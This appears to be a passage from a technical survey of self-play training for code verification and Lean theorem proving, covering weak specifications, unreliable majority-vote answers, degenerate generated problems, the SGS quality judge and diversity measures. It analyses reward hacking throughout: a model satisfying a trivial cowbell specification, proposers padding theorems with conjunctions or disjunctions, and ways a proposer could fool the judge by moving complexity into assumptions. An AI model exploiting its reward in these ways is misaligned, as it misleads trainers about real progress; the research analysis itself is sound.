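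A specification can also be impossible to meet for just a few inputs. If the proposer forgets to require a nonempty list in the largest-number problem, no output is correct for the empty list, since it contains no numbers. A program can't return a 32-bit integer larger than n when n is the largest 32-bit integer.

Wilf and colleagues say their compilation step checks that a specification is logically consistent as well as valid Verus code. But the placeholder makes Verus accept the postconditions without checking a program against them, so contradictory ones should pass too. The solver then fails all ten attempts at such a specification and learns nothing. It gets the same "impossible" label as a specification that is merely too hard and stays in the pool, where it uses up ten more attempts in every later round.

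Other checks could catch more of these faults:

| Fault | What happens to the solver's attempts | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax or types | All fail | Compile the specification with a placeholder program |
| Weak postcondition | Wrong programs pass | Test whether the specification rejects outputs known to be wrong |
| Contradictory preconditions | Every program passes | Ask the verifier to prove a false statement from the preconditions alone |
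| Contradictory or unimplementable postcondition | All fail | Search for a permitted input that has no valid output |

An accepted program rules out the last fault, provided that the preconditions allow at least one input and the verifier requires the program to finish. Without the requirement to finish, a program could satisfy any specification by running forever.

The danger is greater when a model earns a reward for the specification itself. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications for existing code and gives zero reward for `ensures true`, which requires nothing of the output, and `requires false`, which permits no inputs. Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies could earn more than a meaningful one that fails to verify, and the model might take many updates to recover. A filter that matched only those exact phrases would miss `requires n < n`, which also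 permits no inputs.

### What a rising verifier reward shows

Tan found weak specifications in a training run that had looked very successful. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny problems translated from programming exercises. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. On 265 other problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

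The partial credit explains little of this rise. Even if every unverified program had compiled and earned the 0.1 credit, an average of 0.581 would require 53.4% of the programs to verify (0.534 + 0.1 × 0.466 ≈ 0.581). So the model had learned to satisfy at least half of the specifications.

Some of those specifications required very little. One problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another, about the remaining area of a farm, included a function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called it. The cowbell program doesn't solve the intended problem, while the farm program is correct, although the model didn't have to work anything out. Tan's logs contained the outputs for only five of the 265 problems, so we can't tell how much of the total reward came from cases like these.

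His reward did include checks against cheating, and was zero for any program that changed the preconditions or postconditions, assumed a falsehood or turned verification off. The cowbell and farm programs passed these checks because the faults were in the specifications he had supplied.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny problems from a wider collection for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty. He kept 1,149, including only 196 of the 677 that came from the same source as his first set. On held-out problems from the filtered set, a new run's reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Tan considers this lower reward a better measure of programming ability. The two runs aren't directly comparable, though, because the filter also removed easy problems and he changed the output format.

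In Tan's last experiment, the model could make up to four attempts at a problem and see Dafny's error messages after each failure. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 31.1% of problems within four attempts after training, up from 5.4% before. Tan reports the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but this comparison is less informative because 9.7% is a smaller model's average reward for one attempt. Very little of the larger model's success came from repairing programs after an error message, as 87 of the 90 successes in the logged test runs came on the first attempt.

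### Answers without a sound checker

Weak specifications are a problem even with a sound checker. When a system has no such checker for its own problems, the reference answers may also be wrong. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model, the proposer, to write mathematics questions in ordinary language and another, the solver, to answer them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the reference. The system trains on questions for which three to seven answers match the reference, and the proposer's reward is highest when half of the ten match.

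The questions on which the solver often gives different answers are also those on which the majority answer is most likely to be wrong. If the solver gets a question right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, sampling more answers only makes the mistake more likely to win the vote. Training then rewards the mistake and makes the correct answer less probable.

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of these reference answers for a four-billion-parameter model, once taking GPT-4o's answers as the truth and once taking Gemini's.

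| Training step | Accuracy according to GPT-4o | Accuracy according to Gemini | Solver's average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 60 | Not measured | 42.2% | 46.52 |

The questions also got harder. The solver from step 15 agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the questions from that step, but on only 47% of those from step 45. GPT-4o and Gemini make mistakes too, probably more on hard questions, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both measurements show a large decline.

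The solver kept improving until only about half of its reference answers were right. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse when 70.6% were still right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong answers aren't the only cause of the later decline. They suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied and strengthens the model's existing biases.

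*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets its reference answers by running code. A model writes a Python program and an input, and Python computes the output. If the program returns x² − x and the input is 7, the output is 42. The model may then have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that gives 42. For the second task, both 7 and −6 are correct. The reference answer is correct however hard it is for the model to predict, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input. Zhao and colleagues test this by running each program twice, but this can miss programs with random outputs. A program that returns 1 on 90% of runs and 0 on the rest gives the same result twice 82% of the time.

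In a third kind of task, the model writes a program from a description and some example inputs and outputs. Python tests the program on further examples the model hasn't seen, so a program that is wrong only on untested inputs still gets the full reward. Verus would check every permitted input, but it would need a formal specification.

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero had a higher average score on mathematics than Absolute Zero with all four models they tried, for example 49.93 to 46.42 with the four-billion-parameter model, even though Absolute Zero's answers were more reliable. R-Zero practised on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on Python programs, so the subject of the problems may have mattered more than the accuracy of the answers over a run this short.

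## How generated problems become trivial or contrived, and what a quality judge changes

A proposer can earn a high reward for problems that teach the prover nothing, even when the checker never accepts a wrong answer. The usual reward depends on how often the prover fails, and a prover can fail often on a theorem that contains no difficult idea.

### Making a hard theorem out of easy facts

Suppose the prover can prove each of 14 unrelated facts on 90% of its attempts. One fact might be that x² is never negative, and another that 7 divides 91. The proposer joins all 14 with "and" to make a single theorem. If the prover's failures on the facts are independent, it proves the theorem with probability

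0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23.

The reward is 1 − s, or zero if all eight attempts at a theorem fail. On average, the proposer gets 0.10 for any one of the facts and 0.65 for the joined theorem. The joined theorem therefore counts as about as hard as one that needs an idea the prover finds only one time in four, but its proof just combines 14 proofs the prover can already write. Practising it might make the prover a little more reliable, but wouldn't teach it a new method.

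Choosing problems by success rate doesn't filter out the joined theorem. Eight attempts at it include both successes and failures about 87% of the time, so any method that selects problems with mixed results will usually select it.

The proposer can also keep up with an improving prover just by writing longer theorems. When the prover succeeds on each fact 90% of the time, the proposer earns the most reward with 13 facts. At 95% the best number is about 26, and at 99% about 135. The prover seems to be making rapid progress, since going from 90% to 95% on each fact raises its success rate on the 14-fact theorem from 23% to 49%.

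This can happen without any planning by the proposer, because training makes outputs that earned a high reward more probable, and adding another clause to a theorem is much easier than finding a new idea.

Chen and Li (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that counting proved theorems can be equally misleading. They treat theorems as points in a network, and link two theorems if every prover of a given kind succeeds on them about equally often. They prove that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds, even if the proposer just moves at random between linked theorems, provided the network is well enough connected and some assumptions about how provers learn hold. But they point out that these theorems could all be closely related, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems.

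Some experimental evidence suggests that problems of similar difficulty can differ in value. *CompassPlay* compared two rewards for the proposer on the Python tasks of Absolute Zero: 1 − s, and its own reward, which is higher when training on a task should also help with 32 reference problems in mathematics. Both versions rewarded only tasks that the solver solved on some attempts but not all. Average accuracy with the *CompassPlay* reward was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with 1 − s. A version that didn't reward the proposer scored 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics, so rewarding difficulty brought no gain on mathematics.

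The mathematics result is fairly weak. The three runs with the new reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, slightly more than the gain, and the version without a proposer reward ran only once. The new reward also drew on 32 mathematics problems that the old one didn't use.

### Signs that problems are degenerating

A proposer can make a trivial identity look complicated. For example, (x + 1)⁵ − (x + 1)⁵ = 0 is true because any number minus itself is 0, but expanding one of the two terms hides the repetition. Lean has automatic tactics, such as `ring` for algebra, that prove many identities of this kind in one step. A trainer can run a fixed set of these tactics on every proposal and record the share they prove. If the share rises, the proposer is writing more problems that can be solved without a model.

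Irrelevant assumptions make a theorem harder to prove by distracting the prover. For example, a theorem might state that x² isn't negative, but also assume that y is greater than 3 and that z divides 12. To detect irrelevant assumptions, a program can delete one at a time and check the accepted proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the theorem didn't need that assumption. If Lean rejects it, the assumption may still be unnecessary, because a different proof might not need it.

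A *disjunction* is a statement of the form "A or B or C", and proving any one part proves the whole. Suppose a disjunction has ten parts, one easy to prove and nine false. A prover that tries to prove one part at random will succeed at most one time in ten, so the theorem looks hard. Including an easy part also keeps the proposer from writing a false theorem, which would receive no reward. A proposer can therefore use disjunctions to write theorems that are nearly always provable but that the prover often fails to prove.

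Problems with the other faults are often needlessly long too. Examples include the theorem with 14 facts and Minimo's conjectures that repeatedly multiply by the identity. Dong and Ma's elegance filter targets statements that are long compared with their shortest proof.

| Fault | Example | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial identity | An expression minus itself equals 0 | Share of proposals that a fixed set of automatic tactics proves |
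| Irrelevant assumption | Assume y > 3 and prove that x² ≥ 0 | Share of assumptions that a program can delete without breaking the proof |
| Long disjunction | One easy claim among nine false ones | Share of conclusions that contain "or" |
| Needless length | Fourteen easy facts joined by "and" | Average length of conclusions |

None of these signs is conclusive for a single problem. For example, the natural answer to x² − 4x = 0 is "x = 0 or x = 4", and some good theorems have long statements. Comparing the generated problems with the target problems, and tracking how the difference changes over a run, is more informative. The most important warning sign is that the prover solves more and more generated problems without solving new targets any faster.

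### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues designed Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) to prevent this kind of degeneration in long runs. Its prover, proposer and judge all start as copies of the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The goal is to solve as many as possible of the 3,323 hard problems that the team filtered from Goedel-Pset.

In each round, the prover attempts every target eight times. For each target the prover has never solved, the proposer reads the target and writes one new theorem, with instructions to make the theorem easier than the target and useful for proving it. The prover also attempts each new theorem eight times. It then trains on its accepted proofs of targets and new theorems, leaving out any problem it solved in more than half of its attempts.

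The judge reads each new theorem together with its target and gives three ratings. Relevance runs from 0 for a theorem that is unrelated and trivial, or identical to the target, to 5 for one that would make the target much easier. Complexity runs from 0 for a conclusion that makes a single clear claim to 4 for a long list of unrelated alternatives. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's score is

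relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. The highest possible score is 8.

The proposer's reward is

difficulty × judge's score.

Difficulty is 0 if the prover never proves the theorem, or if its success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the share of the eight attempts that Lean accepts.

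Suppose the target is the inequality a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ ≥ abc(a + b + c), and the proposer writes the lemma x² + y² + z² ≥ xy + yz + zx. The judge might give it 5 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, for a score of 8. If the prover succeeds in four of its eight attempts, and that rate isn't among the highest 30%, the reward is 0.5 × 8 = 4. If the proposer instead hides the lemma among several unrelated alternatives, the judge should rate the complexity at 3 or 4, which makes the reward 0 no matter how hard the theorem is.

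Long training as a Lean prover had left the starting model poor at following other instructions. As proposer, it wrote a theorem in the required format only 51.5% of the time, and as judge, it produced a readable score 54.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning could correct the proposer, but the judge would stay fixed during the run, so Bailey and colleagues first trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. This raised its share of readable scores above 99%. The examples may also have taught it some of GPT-4.1 mini's preferences, so the system might not be guided purely by its own model.

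The run lasted more than 200 rounds. The judge's average score started high, because the proposer's prompt already asked for useful lemmas, and stayed high. The difficulty part of the reward rose, so the proposer was learning to write theorems that were hard for the prover but not impossible. The prover also solved a steadily rising share of targets at least once in a round's eight attempts, which suggests that it wasn't forgetting earlier skills.

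### Removing the parts one at a time

Bailey and colleagues compared the full system with three versions that lacked some of its parts, and with reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

| Version | Proposer reads the target | Judge affects the reward | Proposer trains | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |
| No judge | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly fewer |
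| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Fewer, but more than reinforcement learning alone |
| No targets | No | No | Yes | No more than reinforcement learning alone |

Without the judge, the proposer degenerated about halfway through the run, after some four million model generations. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had a disjunction in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the targets. Its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. In the full system, both measures stayed close to the targets'.

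One target problem required reasoning about a triangle's side lengths in different orders of size. By round 195, the full system was proposing a related problem that assumed one particular order, which is a useful case to solve first. Without the judge, the system produced a convoluted statement full of alternatives from the same target.

The version without the judge also gave the prover many more solvable problems to train on, but the prover solved fewer targets. The extra problems were therefore less useful than the ones they replaced, as the incentive argument predicts. A trainer who tracked only the number of accepted proofs would have preferred this version.

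The low share of disjunctions in the full system isn't independent evidence of quality, though. Under the rubric, the judge must give a 0 specifically to conclusions with many unrelated alternatives, so the low share mainly shows that the proposer learned to satisfy the rubric. A fault not covered by the rubric could have become more common without affecting the judge's score.

In the version without targets, the proposer was prompted to choose any area of mathematics and write an interesting theorem. It learned to write difficult theorems, but these theorems didn't help the prover solve more targets. This version also had no judge, so it should be compared with the version that lacked only the judge, where the prover solved substantially more targets. Showing the proposer the targets therefore seems to have been essential.

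The frozen proposer couldn't degenerate, but it provided less useful practice as the prover mastered its theorems. Eventually the system was doing little more than reinforcement learning on the targets. Even the proposer that ended up producing mostly disjunctions was more useful over the whole run than the frozen one.

Bailey and colleagues compare the frozen version to AlphaProof, whose variants also come from a fixed model. But AlphaProof has hundreds of thousands of variants per target, while SGS writes one theorem per unsolved target in each round. A larger supply might take longer to exhaust. Adding newly labeled examples to the prompt, as in Propose, Solve, Verify, might also help.

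### When the prover stops varying its proofs

The proposer's reward also depends on variety in the prover's attempts. Suppose a prover tries two approaches to a theorem equally often, and only one of them works. Its success rate is 0.5, and the proposer gets a difficulty score of 0.5. If training makes the prover use the same approach nearly every time, its eight attempts will usually all succeed or all fail, and the difficulty score is 0 in either case.

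Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the prover with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The prover's output quickly lost *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its next word is. Success rates clustered at 0 and 1, so the proposer received almost no reward and didn't learn. The system's projected solve rate was essentially the same as that of CISPO without generated problems.

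With their main method, which trains the prover only on accepted proofs, entropy fell slowly when the prover trained on the target problems alone and stayed stable in the full system. They suggest that new problems keep the prover's output varied, and that a varied prover in turn gives the proposer a useful reward. CISPO might also work with a reward for varied output or a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they didn't test this.

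A trainer who sees the proposer's reward fall should also check the prover. If most success rates are near 0 or 1 and the prover's repeated attempts at a problem look alike, changing the judge or the proposer's prompt probably won't help.

### Fitting a curve to the solve rate

The main measure of success is the *cumulative solve rate*, the share of targets that the prover has solved at least once at any point in training. It can never fall, and it usually rises more and more slowly. To estimate where it would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

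R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the number of generations so far, R₀ is the starting solve rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the number of generations at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how sharply it rises around that point. They set R₀ from the data and chose A, M and B to bring the curve as close as possible to the observed solve rates. They left out the first 100,000 generations, when the solve rate rises unusually fast.

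With made-up values of R₀ = 40%, A = 67%, M = 1 million and B = 1, the solve rate is 53.5% after one million generations, 60.3% after three million and 64.3% after nine million. Changing the values to A = 70%, M = 1.31 million and B = 0.75 gives solve rates of 53.5%, 59.5% and 64.3% at the same points. The two curves stay less than one percentage point apart between one and nine million generations, even though their ceilings differ by three points.

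Real runs provide many more than three data points, so the fits may be better than this example suggests. When Bailey and colleagues left out the last 30% of the data, the full system's estimated ceiling fell by 1.6%. They also fitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, and the estimated ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They recommend caution about differences smaller than that and treat the fits as a supplement to the observed results.

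### How large the gains are

The comparison with reinforcement learning is the stronger result. Bailey and colleagues tried three ways of training on the targets alone, tuned the learning rate of each, and used the best as their baseline. The full system's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than the baseline's, and its actual solve rate passed the baseline's estimated ceiling within 80 rounds. The second finding doesn't rely on extrapolating the full system's curve.

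The baseline solved 1,977 of the 3,323 targets (59.5%) in four million generations. After eight million generations, the full system had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline missed. This is a real gain, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline because the full system used twice as many generations and the comparison includes only targets that this particular baseline run failed to solve.

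The full system solved at most about 63.5% of the targets, and that assumes it solved everything the baseline did. Its estimated ceiling of 67.1% is at least 3.5 points higher, so a considerable part of that estimate is extrapolation.

The judge's contribution is much less certain. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it, a difference of 1.6 points, or about 53 targets. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 1.1 points and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is also about 1.6 points, so the observed difference could easily be chance.

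The random-half test also misses an important source of error, the variation in the ceiling between runs with different random choices. It measures only how much the ceiling changes when some of the data from one run are missing. Bailey and colleagues appear to have run each version only once.

The version with the judge was ahead at every point in training, but this is weaker evidence for the judge than it seems, because a cumulative solve rate never falls and a lucky early lead can last a long time. Preventing disjunctions can't explain the early lead, because the version without the judge didn't start producing many of them until about four million generations. The judge may have improved the problems in some other way, perhaps by rewarding relevance, or the early lead may have been luck.

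The proposer's access to the targets seems to have mattered more than the judge. If "7% higher" means percentage points, the baseline's ceiling was about 60%, and the version with targets but no judge beat it by more than five points. If it means 7% of the baseline's ceiling, that ceiling was about 62.7%, and the version without a judge still beat it by nearly three points.

Two other comparisons are less informative. After 6.3 million generations, the trained prover had solved more targets than the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, could solve in four attempts at each. But the trained prover had trained on these same targets, with over a thousand attempts at each. The full system also overtook STP on the same targets after about a million generations, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this to show which parts mattered.

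Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that the system solved. As the prover got closer to solving one of these, the theorem written for it was more likely to be suitable for training. We would expect this if the theorems helped. But the proposer was getting better at writing suitable theorems throughout the run, so the share of suitable theorems might have risen even for targets that the prover never solved. Comparing solved and unsolved targets over the same rounds would help to separate these explanations.

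More runs could settle whether the judge helps. Bailey and colleagues have published the targets and their code, including a separate script for the versions that remove the judge, remove the targets or freeze the proposer. *CompassPlay* also tried a reward that combines difficulty with the judge's score, but its proposer starts from solved targets, so it doesn't repeat the original experiment.

### Could the proposer learn to exploit the judge?

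A proposer that exploits one reward might also exploit the judge's score. Bailey and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions by trial and error. They ran a long test, read the problems it produced, and told the judge to give lower scores to problems with the faults they found. The instructions therefore cover the faults they noticed in that test, but a longer run or a different model might produce others.

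The formula leaves some room for this. An unnecessary assumption removes only one point out of eight. If adding it to a perfect lemma reduces the prover's successes from four in eight to two in eight, the reward rises from 0.5 × 8 = 4 to 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A theorem with no relation to the target can still score 4, half the maximum, if its conclusion is simple and it has no unnecessary assumptions. The description of the highest complexity ratings mostly covers disjunctions and deeply nested logic, so it isn't clear what rating the 14 facts joined by "and" would get.

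The complexity rating also covers only the conclusion, so a proposer could move the complexity into the assumptions. "A or B" is logically equivalent to "if A is false, then B". If A is true, the second version is vacuous, but it could still get the full score of 8 if B looks relevant to the target, because its conclusion is simple and the proof needs its assumption, so the assumption isn't redundant. The rubric has no criterion for contradictory assumptions. A judge would probably notice an assumption like x² + 1 < 0, but might miss a contradiction that takes several steps to find.

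Bailey and colleagues don't report that the proposer did any of this, but the judge's high average score doesn't rule it out, since a judge that misses a fault will give high scores to problems that have it. A better test would mix theorems from early and late rounds and have people, or a different model, rate them without knowing which round each came from. If these ratings fell from early to late rounds while the original judge's scores stayed high, the proposer would probably be exploiting the judge.

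Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model trained on its own judgments of answers, without a reference to compare the answers with, can learn to persuade the judge instead of becoming more accurate. This danger is smaller in SGS because Lean still checks every proof, so the proposer can mislead the judge only about how useful or natural a theorem is.

Bailey and colleagues say a frozen judge was enough to prevent the degeneration they saw, but probably won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the judge on the results of the run. For example, it could learn to give high scores to theorems whose targets the prover solved soon afterwards.

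This proposal mainly addresses the judge becoming outdated, but it could also limit exploitation. A contrived theorem that fooled the judge wouldn't help the prover solve the target, so the judge would learn to score similar theorems lower. However, it is hard to know which theorem helped. A prover may practise a related but useless theorem and soon afterwards solve the target because of something it learned elsewhere. The judge would then learn to reward the useless theorem. Training a second prover without that theorem would show more clearly whether it helped, but would take much more compute.

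*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trains its judge along with the proposer and solver. The judge rates both questions and answers, and gives low scores to questions that are unsolvable or contradict themselves. Part of its reward is for writing scores in a format that a program can read, which keeps the system running but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

Another option is to measure quality with a program instead of a language model. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimization problems, and a conventional solver checks that each has an optimal solution. The reward multiplies scores for validity, whether the proposer's own code finds the right answer, and how informative the problem's structure is. This reward reportedly works better than one based on the solve rate. Persuasive wording doesn't affect the program's score, but a proposer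 can still exploit any gap between what the program measures and what makes a problem useful.

### Rewarding better problems or filtering out bad ones

In SGS, the judge affects only the proposer's reward. If the proposer writes a contrived theorem and the prover succeeds on one to four of its eight attempts, the prover trains on those proofs even if the judge scored the theorem 0. The low score makes the proposer less likely to write similar theorems in later rounds.

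Pu, Weng and colleagues argue in *Survive or Collapse* (2026) that the choice of problems that enter training matters more than how the system rewards them. Their main experiment uses Absolute Zero's task of predicting a program's output, with a filter that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three combinations of rewards they tried. Without it, they tried four combinations, and accuracy fell below 1% under all of them, even when the reward compared the model's predictions with the real output.

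They repeated the experiment in a small language in which a program gives the same output every time it runs. Without the filter, rewarding agreement among the model's own answers still lowered accuracy from about 53% to 38% or less. When the reward used the real output, accuracy stayed near its starting level, at 50% or 58% depending on the proposer's reward. With the filter, it reached 60–63%.

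Lean reliably rejects wrong proofs, so it resembles the small language more than it resembles Python. What caused the collapse that Pu and colleagues saw in Python is therefore unlikely to cause one in SGS. Their filter also tests only whether a program runs and has a definite output, and a contrived problem can easily pass that test.

SGS could also use the judge's score as a filter, training the prover only on theorems that score above some threshold. This would keep the worst theorems out of training immediately. But the prover would have fewer problems to train on, and some that the judge rates as ugly may still be useful. Neither Pu and colleagues nor Bailey and colleagues tested such a filter.

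## Keeping generated problems varied

A judge that rates one theorem at a time can approve every theorem in a set even if all the proofs use the same trick. Take these inequalities for real x and y:

x² + 9 ≥ 6x, x² + 4y² ≥ 4xy, x⁴ + 1 ≥ 2x².

All three inequalities are true, short and suitable for a beginner, but each follows from the fact that a square is never negative. The squares are (x − 3)², (x − 2y)² and (x² − 1)². A proposer could write thousands more like them, and a prover trained on them would get very good at completing the square but learn nothing about induction or divisibility. A trainer therefore has to measure the variety of the whole set as well as the quality of each problem.

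### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety compare wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with the others this way, so a low score means varied wording.

Lean can also detect a theorem that restates an old one. Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, use the command `exact?`, which searches for an existing theorem that proves a statement in one step. Their system runs this command on every new conjecture, searching Lean's library, the theorems the system has already proved and the conjectures it has accepted. If the search succeeds, the system discards the conjecture. This catches conjectures that only rename variables or state a special case of a stronger theorem, but it would probably keep all three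 inequalities above, since none immediately implies another.

Kasaura and colleagues also give an example of why the number of theorems is a poor measure of variety. Their system wrote a conjecture first and then tried up to 16 times to prove it. With a fixed budget, it produced an average of 106 theorems per run, and in 5 of 20 runs it proved a fairly difficult target theorem from topology. A simpler system that wrote each statement together with its proof produced 328 theorems per run but never found the target.

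Their explanation is that the simpler system favours easy theorems. If s is the probability that the model writes a given statement and r is the probability that an attempted proof of it works, the theorem turns up in proportion to s·r. With N attempts at each statement, the proportion becomes s·(1 − (1 − r)^N). Suppose the model writes two statements equally often, and r is 0.9 for one and 0.05 for the other. The easier one turns up 18 times as often in the simpler system, but only about 1.8 times as often with 16 attempts. The simpler system also had no `exact?` check, so some of its 328 theorems may have been near-copies.

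Other measures compare meaning. An *embedding* model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The *Vendi score* combines the similarities between all pairs in a set of n texts into an effective number of distinct ones:

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by n. Four questions that consist of two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, have eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0 and a score of 2. Four copies of one question score 1.

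With formal proofs, a program can also record which lemmas and tactics each accepted proof uses. For the three inequalities, it might find `sq_nonneg`, Lean's lemma that squares are nonnegative, in every proof. STP uses this kind of record to limit how often one lemma appears in its prompts, and it uses embeddings to set its weights towards unproved statements. The record covers only theorems the prover has proved, though, and it can miss lemmas used by automatic tactics.

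### Different words, same solution

R-Zero, which trains a solver on its own majority answers, penalizes repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by shared word sequences and subtracts more from the proposer's reward for questions in larger groups. But Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the penalty shrank during training while the questions that reached the solver became more repetitive.

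They identify two gaps in the penalty. It compares only questions in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat a type of question from an earlier round without penalty. It also compares only wording, so it can miss questions that have the same underlying math. For example, one question might describe chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs in total, and another might describe 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels in total. The questions share few words, but both reduce to x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28, which gives 4 rabbits in the first and 4 cars in the second.

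R-Diverse, their modified version of R-Zero, compares solutions instead. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, and an embedding model turns the function into a vector. The two questions above should produce nearly the same function. Li and colleagues argue that even faulty code is good enough for this comparison because it usually preserves the structure of the solution.

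The system also stores the vectors of all earlier questions of suitable difficulty. A new question then incurs the penalty

½ · max(0, closest − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average − 0.25),

where "closest" is its similarity to the most similar stored question and "average" is its mean similarity to all of them. With values of 0.9 and 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, which cancels half of the highest possible reward for difficulty, 0.5. The first term discourages copies of a single question, and the second discourages new questions on familiar ground. To limit forgetting, stored questions make up 30% of the solver's training set.

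The average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

| Starting model | System | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | R-Zero | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 billion parameters | R-Diverse | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | R-Zero | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | R-Diverse | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Zero and R-Diverse performed similarly after three rounds. The main difference is that R-Zero declined after that, while R-Diverse didn't. Huang and colleagues had suspected that a lack of variety contributed to R-Zero's decline. This result supports their suspicion, because R-Diverse also trains on majority answers that may be wrong.

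Removing the stored questions lowered the smaller model's score after five rounds from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the comparison of solutions instead lowered it to 50.5. Li and colleagues give no error ranges, so it's uncertain which part matters more. The extra variety didn't disrupt the choice of difficulty. In each round, the solver that the proposer had trained against answered between 47% and 51% of a sample of new questions correctly, with GPT-4o's answers treated as correct.

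R-Diverse only partly succeeded at its main task of reducing repetition. GPT-4o compared new questions with similar earlier ones and judged whether they were equivalent. By this measure, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse, while it rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero.

R-Diverse works with questions in ordinary language, and Li and colleagues haven't tested it on formal proof. A Lean version might not need the code-writing model, because an accepted proof already shows how the prover solved the problem. It would still need a way to compare proofs that end in the same automatic tactic for different reasons.

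### Blocking words at random

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) also starts from R-Zero but leaves the proposer's reward unchanged. Instead, it prevents the proposer from writing a randomly chosen 15% or 25% of the tokens in its vocabulary, except the few needed for the required format. The selection changes with each batch.

This makes a fixed template unreliable. If a template needs eight particular tokens and each is available with probability 0.75, all eight are available in only about 10% of batches (0.75⁸). But the proposer could still ask the same question in other words, so it isn't obvious that blocking tokens should make the mathematics more varied.

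Their measurements suggest that it does to some extent. Without blocking, the larger of their two proposers, with eight billion parameters, had mostly collapsed by the second round. The solver's average agreement with its own majority answer had risen from 71% to 92%, so most questions were too easy to be useful. Self-BLEU stayed flat and didn't reveal the collapse. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the Vendi score was about 15 effective question types higher. To test whether faulty problems explained the extra variety, Dineen and colleagues also compared only the last round's questions of suitable difficulty. With blocking, the score was still 7.5 higher among those that GPT-4.1 mini rated well-posed, and 2.8 higher among those whose answers it rated correct. They conclude that the sound questions were more varied too. These differences aren't directly comparable with the 15, because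 they cover only part of the questions.

The effect on the solver depended on its size:

| Share of tokens blocked | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The 4.4-point gain for the larger model comes mostly from small sets of competition problems. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 3.3% to 11.1%, which is between two and three more problems out of 30, while accuracy on MATH500, a larger set, fell slightly. A second experiment is more convincing. Dineen and colleagues trained a fresh model only on questions whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed. It averaged 41.3% when trained on questions from the run with blocking and 38.2% when trained on those from the run without, so the questions themselves seem to have been better.

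Blocking tokens would probably be harder in Lean than in English. An English question can avoid the word "prime" by describing what a prime is, but a formal statement may not compile without the token it needs. Exempting all of Lean's keywords and common library names from blocking could prevent such failures, but it would leave the proposer freer to reuse a template.

### Taking ideas from documents

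A proposer that writes questions from its own knowledge can also run out of new ones. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage from one of 20,000 documents and asks for a question whose answer the passage supports. The same model then tries to answer without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest when half the attempts succeed.

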